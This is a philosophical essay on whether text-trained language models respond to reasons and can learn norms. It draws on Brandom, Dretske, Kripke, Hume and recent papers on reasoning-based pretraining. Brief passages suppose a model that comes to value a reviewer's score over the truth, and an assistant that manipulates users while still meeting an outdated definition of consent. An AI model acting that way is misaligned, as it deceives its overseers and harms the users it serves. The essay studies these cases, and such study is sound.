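A model that only predicts the eleventh text won't necessarily change its answer in this way, because people may keep copying the old notice after the flood. The test also needs a control, because post-training may have taught the model to become cautious whenever a text mentions a fault. For example, mentioning that the lorry's fuel gauge is broken should not change the model's answer about the bridge.

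The *basis test* checks whether the reason produces the output. Philosophers distinguish having good reasons for a belief from holding the belief for those reasons. The basing relation is the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Two jurors may hear the same conclusive evidence, and one may convict because of it while the other convicts because she dislikes the defendant's face. Most accounts of basing require that the reason cause or sustain the belief. Keith Lehrer objected with the example of a lawyer who believes, because of a tarot reading, that his client is innocent of a gruesome murder. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves it, but the crime is so horrific that the argument alone would never have convinced him. Lehrer held that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, even though his trust in the cards sustains the belief.

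Even if Lehrer is right about knowledge, the lawyer's belief does not respond to the argument, and that matters for a learner. If a colleague found a mistake in the argument, the lawyer would keep his belief because it rests on the cards. He fails the defeat test for the same reason he fails the basis test.

It is also not quite enough for a reason to cause the output. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His wish caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason. There is no agreed account of what it takes to cause something "in the right way". For a model, a workable substitute is to vary the text systematically and check that the output changes when the edits alter what a gauge reading supports, but not when they alter only the wording.

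Behaviour alone sometimes doesn't show which reasons a model is responding to. A mechanic whose gauge reading and sales target both support fitting new brake pads will still recommend them if either consideration is removed. To find which reasons matter, researchers have to remove the considerations separately and together, or alter states inside the network, as Li and colleagues did with a network's representation of the Othello board. If the model cites a reason, that reason must be one of those that made a difference to its behaviour. Experiments on stated reasons provide evidence about how often this is the case.

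A learner can pass these tests in arithmetic and fail them in medicine, so sensitivity to reasons varies by degree and by subject. The tests do not require the learner to be conscious or to regard anything as a reason. Some philosophers think they therefore omit what is essential to responding to a reason.

### Commitments and challenges

Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Robert Brandom, who developed this idea, uses the example of a parrot trained to squawk "that's red" at red things. The parrot may sort colours as reliably as a person, but Brandom holds that it lacks the concept because it doesn't grasp what follows from something's being red, such as that it is coloured and not green. In his *Making It Explicit* (1994), a speaker who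 asserts a sentence undertakes a commitment, becoming responsible for what follows from the sentence and for defending it if challenged. Listeners keep track of what each speaker is committed to and what each is entitled to say.

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, applies this approach to language software by distinguishing conforming to norms from participating in them. A captioning program that outputs "there is a tiger" for a picture of a tiger conforms to a norm of English. When a person says the same words, a friend can ask why, and may point out that the animal has spots and is therefore a leopard. The person can accept the correction or dispute the friend's authority to make it. Schlangen argues that such exchanges are central to language. He cites a study of several languages that found an attempt to repair a misunderstanding about every 1.4 minutes, and another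 in which about half of small infants' early attempts to communicate led to repair. Disputes over what a word means occasionally reach the courts, as in 1893, when the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes count as vegetables for purposes of taxation.

On this view, a text predictor does not respond to reasons, however low its loss, because it takes on no commitments. Schlangen considers the objection that a sufficiently accurate system would never need correcting, so nobody could tell whether it was participating or merely conforming. He replies that this assumes the data contain a single correct set of norms. There is no such set for a word like "weed", since gardeners disagree about which plants to call weeds and may have to argue it out.

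The answer worked better against the captioning programs of 2022 than it does against present-day assistants, which offer grounds when a user challenges them and withdraw claims. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) responds that undertaking a commitment requires a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you and you bear the consequences. He argues that no behaviour can establish that a system has such a position. Drawing on Wittgenstein's remarks on rule-following, he infers that no fact about an isolated system determines its normative status. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

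This defence is consistent, but it turns the theory into an account of standing, of who must answer for a false caption. Schlangen and Fenoglio both sensibly reply that people and organisations must. Whether the caption would have changed if the picture had been different is a separate question, about the program. Liability and responsiveness to evidence can also occur separately in people. A clerk whose employer carries all the liability may weigh evidence scrupulously, and a surgeon who is personally liable may ignore it. The part of Brandom's theory that carries over to the three tests is the idea of a challenge, which is a defeater that someone raises in conversation. A model that drops a true claim as soon as a user frowns at it has failed that challenge, because a frown gives no reason to doubt the claim.

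Brandom's work can also support a more favorable view of language models. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) argues that his theory of meaning suits these models because it locates meaning in how sentences follow from one another and in the norms of language users, rather than in a link between words and things. A model that learns from text has a great deal of material on what people infer from what, and it would need this material to pass the defeat test. The paper also proposes a consensus theory of truth for language models, with reinforcement learning from human feedback as one source of its norms. Consensus is hard to accept as a standard for claims about the world, because a bridge may give way even if all the raters agree that it will hold.

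### Causes that work because of what they indicate

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske gave an account that does not require a community. He asked how the meaning of an internal state could affect what a body does. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the glass would have shattered even if her words had meant nothing. Perhaps brain states likewise affect behavior only through their physical properties.

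He answered that learning can give meaning a role in explaining behavior. A state indicates something if, under normal conditions, it occurs only when that thing is present. A bird that eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, vomits and then avoids monarchs. Before the meal, some state of the bird already indicated that kind of insect. The meal connected this state to avoidance because of what the state indicated. In a thermostat, a metal strip indicates the temperature and switches on the heating, but an engineer connected the two. What the strip indicates explains why the engineer connected them, but it doesn't give the thermostat a reason of its own.

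By this standard a trained network is closer to the bird. The engineers of the Othello network wrote the loss function, but they did not choose which internal state would represent the pieces on the board. Training strengthened one state's influence on the predicted moves because that state indicated where the pieces were, which helps a network predict legal moves. So on Dretske's theory a text predictor can have operative reasons without commitments or conversation. But the same process will also strengthen the influence of a state that indicates that the writer is a copier, or that the mechanic is one sale short, so many of the predictor's reasons will be reasons to expect a sentence.

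Critics object that what a state indicates still has no effect at the moment of action, because once training is over, the numbers in the network determine the output. A second network that had exactly the same numbers by chance would give the same output, although nothing had ever selected its states for what they indicate. Dretske replied that what a state indicated during learning is a structuring cause, which explains why a trigger has the effect it does. He distinguished this from a triggering cause, which sets off the behaviour now. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ringing, and the electrician's earlier work is the structuring cause that explains why pressing the bell makes a noise.

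This seems a good reply as far as explanation goes. It also shows why the history of a state cannot replace tests on the finished learner. The bird will also avoid the viceroy, a butterfly that looks much like a monarch and that Dretske treats as good to eat. When the bird was learning, the look and the poison occurred together, so one state indicated both. Only a case where one occurs without the other shows that the bird's behaviour follows the look.

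### Attunement through error

Peter Railton thinks that we often respond to reasons without deliberating. "The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale" (2014) argues that intuitions are often learned, in opposition to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who had described moral intuitions as quick emotional reactions that people afterwards justify with arguments. On Railton's account, people form expectations, register how far events depart from them, and adjust. With enough varied experience, their quick reactions become attuned to what matters in a situation. An experienced nurse may feel that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she has noticed. If the feeling comes from having seen many patients decline, she is responding to evidence that she cannot yet state.

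The simplest model of learning of this kind has one line:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

If the outcome is 1 when a patient with certain signs declines and 0 when she does not, a small learning rate moves the estimate towards the frequency of decline and then keeps it near there. With a rate of 0.1, one bad outcome raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.55. Language-model training uses a far more elaborate version of the same principle, so this theory is the most favorable of the four to a text predictor. However, the model learns from the next token, whereas the nurse learns from what happens to the patient.

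A serious objection to Railton is that this process will attune a learner to anything that reduces its errors, including prejudices. If staff on a ward seldom record the complaints of one group of patients, a nurse who learns from the ward's records will come to think that these patients are rarely in pain. Her confident intuition would then fail the separation test, because it follows the patient's group instead of the patient's condition. Railton could reply that a cue that works only by accident will start to produce errors when the surroundings change, and a learner who still gets feedback will drop it. No way of learning can do better than the feedback it gets, and explicit reasoning from the same records would go wrong too.

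The reply seems right, but it makes attunement to reasons depend on whether mistakes show up as errors. For a text predictor they sometimes do. A patient's file in which later entries record what happened gives a model something close to the nurse's experience, and training on a worked sum penalises a wrong total. But when articles repeat the same popular falsehood, a model that predicts it never registers an error. The theory therefore implies that a predictor will be well attuned to reasons where the text records outcomes and poorly attuned where it records only opinions.

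Railton's nurse is also a problem for defining a reason-sensitive learner as one whose outputs come from the reasons it cites. She might pass the separation and defeat tests, relaxing as soon as someone tells her the monitor is faulty, and still be unable to cite what moved her. It would be odd to deny that she responds to reasons. Citing them correctly is a further ability, worth requiring of a model because it lets other people check what the model relied on.

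### Rules from a few examples

Shaun Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* (2021) that people acquire many of their moral rules by rational statistical inference. Among other things, he tries to explain how children learn distinctions that nobody explains to them. A child who sees a few people scolded for dropping litter concludes that dropping litter is wrong, but not that leaving other people's litter on the ground is just as wrong. The examples fit both a narrow rule against dropping litter and a broad rule against dropping it or leaving it there. Nichols explains the preference for the narrow rule by the size principle, which he took from research on how children learn words. When several rules fit the examples, the rule that covers fewer cases is more probable, and its advantage grows with each additional example.

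Suppose the narrow rule covers four possible violations, all of them ways of dropping something, and the broad rule covers these and four ways of leaving something, which makes eight. The child sees three examples, and all three fall under both rules. If each example is a random draw from the violations that a rule covers, then

P(the three examples | narrow rule) = (1/4)³ = 1/64

P(the three examples | broad rule) = (1/8)³ = 1/512

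The likelihood ratio is 8 in favour of the narrow rule. A child who began with even odds should now give that rule a probability of 8/9, and a child who first thought the broad rule four times as likely should now think the narrow rule twice as likely. This is fairly intuitive, because if leaving litter were also forbidden, it would be a bit of a coincidence that all three people had dropped something.

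Log loss favors the same inference. A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over the eight violations has a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, on each example, while one that spreads it evenly over the four has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Over three examples, the narrow rule reduces the total loss by 2.08 nats, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If Nichols is right about people, training a predictor on written examples of people being scolded would therefore favor the conclusion that a rational child draws, though experiments are needed to show whether a particular network draws it.

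The ratio of 8 depends on the assumption that the examples are drawn at random. If adults scold only what they happen to see, and dropping is much easier to see than leaving, the child would get three examples of dropping under either rule, and the ratio would be close to one. Nichols can accept this, since a rational learner should consider how it came to have its examples. A defeat test could use the same point. The tester would give a model the three examples, ask how probable each rule is, and then add that the person who collected the examples had recorded only cases of dropping. The probabilities should then return to where they started, because the new information undercuts the inference.

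A more basic objection is that the child has learned which rule people enforce but has not yet considered whether it is a good one. A child in a slave-owning society could infer its rules by equally sound statistical reasoning. Nichols in effect replies that he claims only that the inference is rational, not that the rule is correct, and this narrower claim is plausible. But a text predictor that learned this way would be responding to evidential reasons for believing that a community has a rule, not to the practical reasons for the rule, such as broken glass where children play barefoot. The gap David Hume pointed out between "is" and "ought" would still separate "people here forbid this" from "this is wrong".

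## Whether norms can be learned from descriptions

Many philosophers hold that even if a child learned every rule people enforce, such as a ban on dropping litter, the child could not tell from this alone whether breaking those rules is wrong. The same argument can be applied to a system that learns from descriptions of norms.

1. The training data record only what people say, choose or approve of.
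2. No set of facts about what people say, choose or approve of entails what anyone ought to say or do.
3. A learner trained only on such data can learn no more than the data entail.
4. So such a learner never comes under a norm.

People who use the argument tend to leave out the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. "Comes under" must also mean more than being open to other people's judgment by the norm. The interesting conclusion is that the norm can never become the learner's own in a way that affects what the learner produces.

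### From "is" to "ought"

The second premise goes back to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume complained that writers on morality move without notice from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. He thought that "ought" expressed a new relation, which needed explaining. Suppose that eight in ten reviewers prefer a reply telling a patient that her mole is harmless. It does not follow that a model ought to give this reply. It would follow if we added that a model ought to give whatever reply most reviewers prefer, but that premise already contains an "ought".

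Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning*, notes that people call this claim Hume's Law, though they still dispute how to read the passage. Hume may have ruled out only deductive proofs of an "ought" from an "is" (the narrow reading), or every such inference, including probable ones (the broad reading). The narrow claim is hard to deny, but it gives the negative argument little support, because a thousand past sunrises don't entail another one either, though they are evidence for it. The broad claim is more contentious. If thousands of careful people hear both sides and come to condemn a practice, that looks like some evidence that the practice is wrong. A defender of Hume will reply that this inference assumes careful people are reliable about right and wrong, and will ask where that assumption came from.

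*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies the gap to the methods developers use to give models values. Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with records of which output a person preferred. The record is the same whether she preferred it out of deep conviction, on a whim, to fit in, because she misunderstood the options, or to steer the system's later behaviour. Spizzirri concludes that more behavioural data cannot resolve this ambiguity. He makes a similar complaint about Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own outputs according to written principles. The principles contain an "ought", but in his view the model learns only which revisions count as compliant.

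This conflates two questions. The first is why the reviewer preferred an output, a factual question that more data can help answer. For example, a developer could explain the options better, ask her again a week later, or hide her colleagues' answers from her. The second is whether she preferred the better output. Hume's gap concerns this question, and repeating the survey will not answer it.

Spizzirri also considers moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If there are, a learner might be able to estimate them from what people do and say, as it estimates other facts. He replies that realists disagree about what the facts are, and that we would need some way of telling whether a system had tracked them or our biased sample of human behaviour. However, he concedes that realism would turn the problem into one of estimation, which is a large concession because learners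 already estimate things from imperfect evidence.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a related problem about arithmetic, where nobody disputes the right answers. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus, which *Meaning and Rule-Following* sets out as follows:

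x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the sums you have ever done fit both plus and quus. If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. The sceptic asks which fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that we normally assume that what we meant by a word in the past determines how we ought to use it now. The sceptic says that a record of past use is a description and contains no such "ought".

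Kripke had two objections to the reply that you were disposed to answer 125 all along. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) describes one of them, which is that if you mean plus, there are infinitely many truths about how you ought to apply the word, but your dispositions are finite because some numbers are too long for you to take in before you die. The other objection is that dispositions alone leave no room for error. Someone who always forgets to carry is disposed to answer 115. If his dispositions determine what he means, then he means some function that has the value 115 here, and he has calculated it correctly.

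The objection about mistakes applies directly to a trained network, which we can think of as a very large set of dispositions. When GPT-4 decoded a message about planning as one about the apocalypse, its output perfectly fitted some function from coded texts to sentences. We can call the output a mistake only by appealing to the rule of the cipher, which a list of GPT-4's outputs does not include.

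Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, treat a training set as the finite history of use in Kripke's story. They argue that success on a finite test, even one with new examples, does not establish that a model has learned the rule. To illustrate this, they trained models on sums up to a certain length and tested them on slightly longer ones. The table gives the share of correct answers for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model that they trained on numbers of up to 20 digits.

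| Form of training | Up to 20 digits | 21 or 22 digits | 23 or 24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums as ordinary text | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Text plus numerical codes and extra training on columns and carries | 99% | 73% | 10% |
| Text plus markers that line up the digits in columns | 92% | 73% | 34% |

The markers contain no instructions for carrying, yet they raised accuracy on the longest sums from zero to a third. This supports part of Kripke's point, because a finite set of correct sums did not determine how the model would continue, and structure the researchers supplied made much of the difference. But the failures are weaker evidence that the models lacked the rule. People also make mistakes when they add long numbers in their heads, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate failing to apply the rule from failing to represent long numbers.

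Kripke's problem is also too general to show that learners trained on text are at a special disadvantage, because a schoolchild has done only finitely many sums too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes two main ways of answering the sceptic directly. Reductive dispositionalists try to find dispositions that do determine meaning, and non-reductionists hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a fact that needs no explanation in other terms. Kripke described a third answer on Wittgenstein's behalf, which is that 125 is correct for 68 + 57 because a community of speakers would accept it and would correct someone who answered 5. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke did not himself endorse the sceptical argument.

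Barman and colleagues think that the communal answer separates people from models, because a speaker takes part in a continuing practice, whereas a model is tested against a fixed record of judgments. They also point out that the practice determines which continuation is correct but doesn't explain how anyone manages to produce it. This second point weakens the contrast, because if correctness comes from the community, then a model's sums are right or wrong by the same standard as a child's, and how either gets them right is a separate question.

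### What a learner adds to its data

The third premise is false because learners can draw conclusions that their examples do not entail. They do so partly because of how they started out and how they adjust. Plus and quus show this. Both functions predict every sum in your past with certainty, so the likelihood ratio between them is one, and the size principle that Nichols uses to explain how children infer rules cannot decide between them. A learner that settles on plus must have favoured it from the start, perhaps because it is simpler.

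Kripke's reply to appeals to simplicity was that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about, and the sceptic denies that there is any fact about what you meant. This is a fair reply to someone who offers simplicity as a theory of meaning, but it does not stop a learner from continuing the sums correctly. Barman and colleagues make a similar reply to learning in the limit, in which a learner takes a general claim to be true until the first counterexample. They object that this assumes the words in the claim keep the same meaning as the cases accumulate. This objection also concerns whether the learner is justified, not whether it will get the next case right.

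A defender of the argument could weaken the third premise to say that a learner can infer only more facts of the same kind as its data, so it can infer what people will say next but never what they ought to say. But children seem to learn what people ought to do from scoldings, stories, smiles and complaints, all of which can be described without using "ought". If the weakened premise were true, no child could have learned from her upbringing that cruelty is wrong. The defender might answer that children are born with some moral sense, and that experience only fills in the details. In that case people get the missing premise from evolution, and it is unclear why a network could not get it from its designers.

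Spizzirri contrasts models with children for a different reason. He writes that human moral development is a continuous process of engagement, and that psychologists can watch it and intervene when it stalls. Training, by contrast, extracts values from data once and then freezes them. This difference is real, but Hume's argument does not depend on it, because each correction a parent makes is still a fact about the parent, however many came before.

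Others think the child's part in the exchange is what matters. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses Gubelmann, who holds that reinforcement learning from human feedback brings language models into norm-governed linguistic practice. The paper replies that people merely use the models within such practices. It argues that taking part in them requires experience, intentionality and accountability, and that a model does not understand a reward as a reason or consider whether to accept it. That may well be true of the reward signal, which changes the network's weights without appearing in anything the model reads. It is less clearly true of a written objection, which is part of the text the model responds to. The reply rests on a theory of what it takes to be an agent, not on a gap between descriptions and norms.

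The first premise is misleading as well. A base model's training text records what people wrote, but much of what they wrote is normative. People accuse one another of copying a notice without checking it, explain why that was careless, and sometimes apologise. In a slave-owning society, some people write pamphlets against slavery, and these contain arguments with an "ought" in the premises as well as the conclusion. "Someone wrote that slavery is wrong" does not entail that slavery is wrong, but a learner that models such a pamphlet has to model how its conclusions follow from its premises, and so it can acquire the argument along with the fact that someone made it. Normative text can therefore give a learner the means to criticise a custom, though log loss rewards predicting the slave-owners' replies as much as predicting the pamphlets.

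### Supplying the missing premise

Developers could also supply an "ought" themselves and use data to answer the factual questions that remain. Suppose they decide that a model ought to state what is true. Whether it should say that a bridge will hold then depends on whether the bridge will hold, which is a factual question that data can help answer. Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson propose a similar approach to ethics, in which principles are written as explicit rules and data are used to establish the facts.

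Spizzirri objects that assuming a normative framework "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". His example is assistance games, in which a machine assumes that a person has a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score, and estimates that function from her behaviour. He says that assuming human values take this form is already a normative commitment, and he thinks the assumption is false. He follows Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single ranking can represent them.

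Spizzirri is right that the gap moves, but moving it is useful. A stated premise gives developers a single sentence to defend, which critics can read and dispute. Otherwise, developers have to treat each of a million preference records as if it showed which output was better. Human moral arguments also need premises. Spizzirri's objection to utility functions counts against one premise. The premise that a model should state what is true does not require anyone to weigh liberty against equality, although it leaves a great deal undecided, including how to tell a frightened patient bad news.

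A further worry, more central to Spizzirri's paper, is that developers train a system to meet a fixed target while the system's own use changes what the target's words mean. He gives the example of consent, which at first means a user's explicit approval. Later, an assistant becomes so close to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused, and it can manipulate them while still satisfying the old definition. Spizzirri calls such a target a closed specification and does not think that periodic retraining makes it open, because each round aims at another fixed target. He admits that critics could see his alternative, an open specification that changes with moral practice, as a placeholder for a solution. The worry about consent is still a good reason to keep revising norms after training, but a norm going out of date is a separate problem from a system being unable to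 learn one.

### Norms from a system's function

A heart that stops pumping has failed at something, unlike a stone that does not pump, because hearts have a function. If training gives a language model a function, the model is subject to a norm regardless of what its training data contain.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, develop this idea to explain how a model's internal states could be about the world. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and natural selection favoured them because their activity carries information about edges. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there. Learning, like natural selection, can create functions, and with them comes what they call "descriptive normativity", a standard by which a state can be correct or incorrect. The standard applies even to a system that rarely meets it.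 Prey animals regularly react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator, but the false alarms are still errors.

If this is right, the conclusion of the negative argument is false as it stands, because a base model has the function of predicting the next token and can fail at it. However, the norm is to match the text, and a model may satisfy it perfectly by saying that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that this proximate function does not involve the world. They look instead for an ultimate function, something the model is supposed to achieve by predicting tokens. They argue that human feedback supplies one when reviewers reward truthful answers, so a false answer then counts as a failure.

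They also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone could supply a function of this kind in games. A network that predicts Othello moves does best if it learns the rules, so it may acquire the function of predicting legal moves. But predicting recorded moves amounts to predicting legal ones here only because the recorded players followed the rules. If players had cheated in one game out of twenty, the network with the lowest loss would assign illegal moves probabilities that matched how often they occurred. The network would then count as successful when it predicted a cheat's move, which suggests that its function had been to predict recorded moves all along.

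Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, state the same difficulty more precisely. They grant that a base model may represent the world and ask whether it has beliefs. A belief, unlike other representations, is defective if it is false. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my belief is defective, but I can imagine the same thing without making a mistake. The states of a base model are supposed to help it fit its training text, and a simple but false representation of the world might do that better than a true one. The false representation would not be defective by that standard, so they conclude that it would not be a belief.

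They draw a similar conclusion about coherence. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, which is why their beliefs ought to be consistent. A base model learns from text that is full of them, so it seems to owe fidelity to that text and not coherence. To state this for degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim p from its answers to "Is it the case that p?":

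credence(p) = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)]

Suppose writers often agree with whatever a questioner suggests. In the training text, 70% of answers to whether the bridge will hold are "yes", and 60% of answers to whether it will not hold are also "yes". The rest are "no". A model that fits this text perfectly has credences of 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 1.3. Probabilities for a claim and its negation should add up to 1.

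The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that whenever credences break the laws of probability, as these do, some coherent credences are more accurate however the facts turn out. The proof uses a measure of inaccuracy such as the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between the credences and the truth, counting true claims as 1 and false ones as 0. In the bridge example, the coherent credences 0.55 and 0.45 always have a lower score than the incoherent ones. The last column assumes that writers ask the two questions equally often.

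| Credence that it will hold, and that it will not | Brier score if it holds | Brier score if it gives way | Average log loss on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.650 | 0.64 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 | 0.69 |

The coherent credences are closer to the truth whatever happens to the bridge, but a model that adopts them predicts the writers less well. A learner whose only function is to predict text therefore has reason to stay incoherent. Hofweber and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model for truthfulness changes this. Truth can then become the standard for the model's states, and norms of coherence follow because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

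Even after fine-tuning, it is hard to tell whether a model that contradicts itself has failed to be coherent or has accurately reproduced its incoherent training text. To distinguish the two, Hofweber and colleagues propose pre-training a model on text whose degree of incoherence the researchers control. They report that in their own related work, the model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in such text, but the way it revised its beliefs fell far short of the Bayesian ideal.

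One weakness of the view that norms come from functions is that the norm can depend on the designers' purposes rather than on the system. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a base model might have beliefs if developers chose its training text for being true, but not if the text merely happened to be true. Two networks could then have the same weights and give the same answers, though only one had beliefs. That may be an acceptable way to decide what counts as a malfunction, but it doesn't help predict what either network will do.

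The other weakness is that Kripke's problem returns. Suppose reviewers reward a model for true answers and recognise the truth nearly every time. The model's function could then be to state what is true, to state what reviewers believe, or to get a high score, and the same history of rewards fits all three. If a reviewer who trusts the old notice about the bridge rewards a false answer, the model has fulfilled the second and third functions but not the first. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that the model has failed, while Spizzirri holds that such a system really values the score. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may connect a model only to what people take to be true. The training history does not decide between these descriptions, but experiments on cases where reviewers are wrong could show which best predicts the model's behaviour.

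### Representing, conforming and being guided

Representing a norm, conforming to it and being guided by it are different. A tax cheat may know the tax code thoroughly and still break it. A small child with no income complies with the code without having heard of it. An accountant is guided by the code if she enters a figure because the code requires it, and corrects the figure when she finds she misread a clause.

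Barman and colleagues found that models can represent a rule and conform to it without being guided by it. They gave Qwen3-32B a written procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and told it to write out every intermediate state before the total. On five-digit numbers, it got 90 of 100 totals right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90 cases. In the other 66, it probably reached the total some other way, although it could have followed the procedure and made a mistake only in writing out the states. On 35-digit numbers, it got only 39 totals right.

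In another of their experiments, models wrote a general formula for a school word problem and then applied it to a matching problem with different quantities. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It solved 181 of the 191 matching problems when the quantities were ordinary, but only 90 when the researchers greatly extended the range of the numbers. The formula was the same in both conditions, so writing the correct formula did not guarantee that the model could apply it.

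The negative argument does not show that a descriptive learner cannot represent norms or conform to them. The text it learns from is full of norms, and predicting writers who observe a norm means producing text that observes it too. The remaining question is whether norms can guide the learner, which philosophers who deny that models can follow rules address more directly. Fenoglio applies his view of norms as social practice to arithmetic, and holds that a machine can match the regularities of addition without following its rule. Spizzirri uses guidance control, the capacity to respond to reasons through one's own mechanisms, to argue that a system trained against a fixed reward becomes sensitive to the reward and not to the moral considerations behind it. He compares such a system to a lookup table that returns 2 for 1 + 1, rather than a calculator that works out the answer.

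The comparison is useful, but it does not support such a general conclusion. The network that learned addition modulo 113 was trained on a fixed objective, yet it moved from something like a lookup table to a general method. A fixed target can therefore produce a learner that responds to what makes an answer correct. Spizzirri accepts that he has no criteria for telling genuine responsiveness from a good simulation in a particular system. The separation, defeat and basis tests are a partial substitute, since they can distinguish a model that follows the norm from one that follows what usually accompanies it.

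Log loss makes a base model unlikely to be guided by norms, and Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" contributes little. When writers often violate a norm, training favours a network that represents the norm and also estimates when writers will violate it.

Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" limits what anyone can justify by pointing to the data. A model that has learned the case against slavery from abolitionist pamphlets cannot show that slavery is wrong by reporting that people wrote them. It would have to give the arguments, as would a person who learned the case from the same pamphlets.

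## Rewarding reasoning that improves prediction

Several research groups have changed the prediction objective so that a model generates a rationale before it predicts, and training rewards the rationale if the prediction is accurate. Nobody has to write example rationales or define a good one, because the score depends on how well the model predicts the text. If predicting a physics professor's answer requires reasoning about physics, this training should encourage that reasoning directly.

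In *STaR* (2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write rationales for questions with known answers and kept those that led to the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for a rationale that would lead there. They fine-tuned the model on both kinds of rationale and repeated the process. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the training loss as the usual log loss on the rationales and answers that were kept. A survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), describes the gains as comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. With yes-or-no questions, the filter let through worthless rationales, because these often reach the right answer by luck. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) extended the idea to ordinary web text. According to *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), the Quiet-STaR model generates a short thought after every token to try to predict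 later tokens better.

### One point for the right continuation

Reinforcement Pre-Training, or RPT, treats each position in a text as a small problem with a checkable answer. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), who introduced it, have the model read the text so far, generate a rationale and then commit to a continuation of one or more tokens. The reward is

r = 1 if the continuation matches the text exactly and stops at the end of a token

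r = 0 otherwise

The model generates eight responses for each context. The update makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. It applies to the rationale as well as the prediction, so the model learns to produce more rationales like those that came before correct predictions.

Dong and colleagues used OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions, and used a small model to pick out the tokens that are hard to predict. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which could already generate long rationales. After RPT, the model correctly predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens in a held-out set, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting directly. When the original model wrote a rationale first, it got only 1.4%, so a large part of what the model learned from RPT was how to use rationales for an unfamiliar task. RPT also raised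 the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 68.9% to 71.1%.

Dong and colleagues then gave several models further reinforcement learning on questions with verifiable answers and tested them on 200 more. The RPT model reached 58.3% and the original model 52.7%. A model that had continued ordinary pre-training on the same mathematical text reached 13.0%. This last score is a poor measure of what ordinary prediction can achieve, because training on short published solutions probably damaged the model's ability to generate long rationales. The researchers acknowledge that they worked mainly with one size of model, mostly on mathematics, and did not start from a base model.

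Reinforcement learning may sound like a departure from text prediction, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that log loss is already equivalent to a reward. Suppose the model generates token x with probability q(x). Minimising log loss has the same effect, on average, as giving

reward = 1/q(x) if x is the token in the text, and 0 otherwise

The factor 1/q(x) compensates for how rarely the model generates an improbable token. Wu and colleagues point out that without the rationale, RPT-style next-token reasoning becomes analogous to standard pre-training.

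Replacing 1/q(x) with a flat reward of 1 does make a difference, however. In the bridge example, where seven writers in ten say "yes", a model that predicts "yes" with probability q has an expected reward under RPT of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

RPT's average reward is highest when q is 1. A model that always predicts "yes", the majority answer, earns 0.7 on average, while one that matches the writers' frequencies earns 0.58. Log loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model gives the measurers' answer a probability of 0.3. Dong and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for some wrong tokens, and performance was about the same.

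They instruct the model to give the "most probable next token", and the rationales they print fit that instruction. In one, the model continues a lesson on the magnitude of vectors. It reasons that teaching materials often put "steps" or "examples" after formulas, looks at how the headings are formatted and guesses what came next in the original. This is sensible reasoning about an author, but it has nothing to do with vectors. In another, the model does some mathematics by comparing two fractions, and also considers whether the next token is a backslash.

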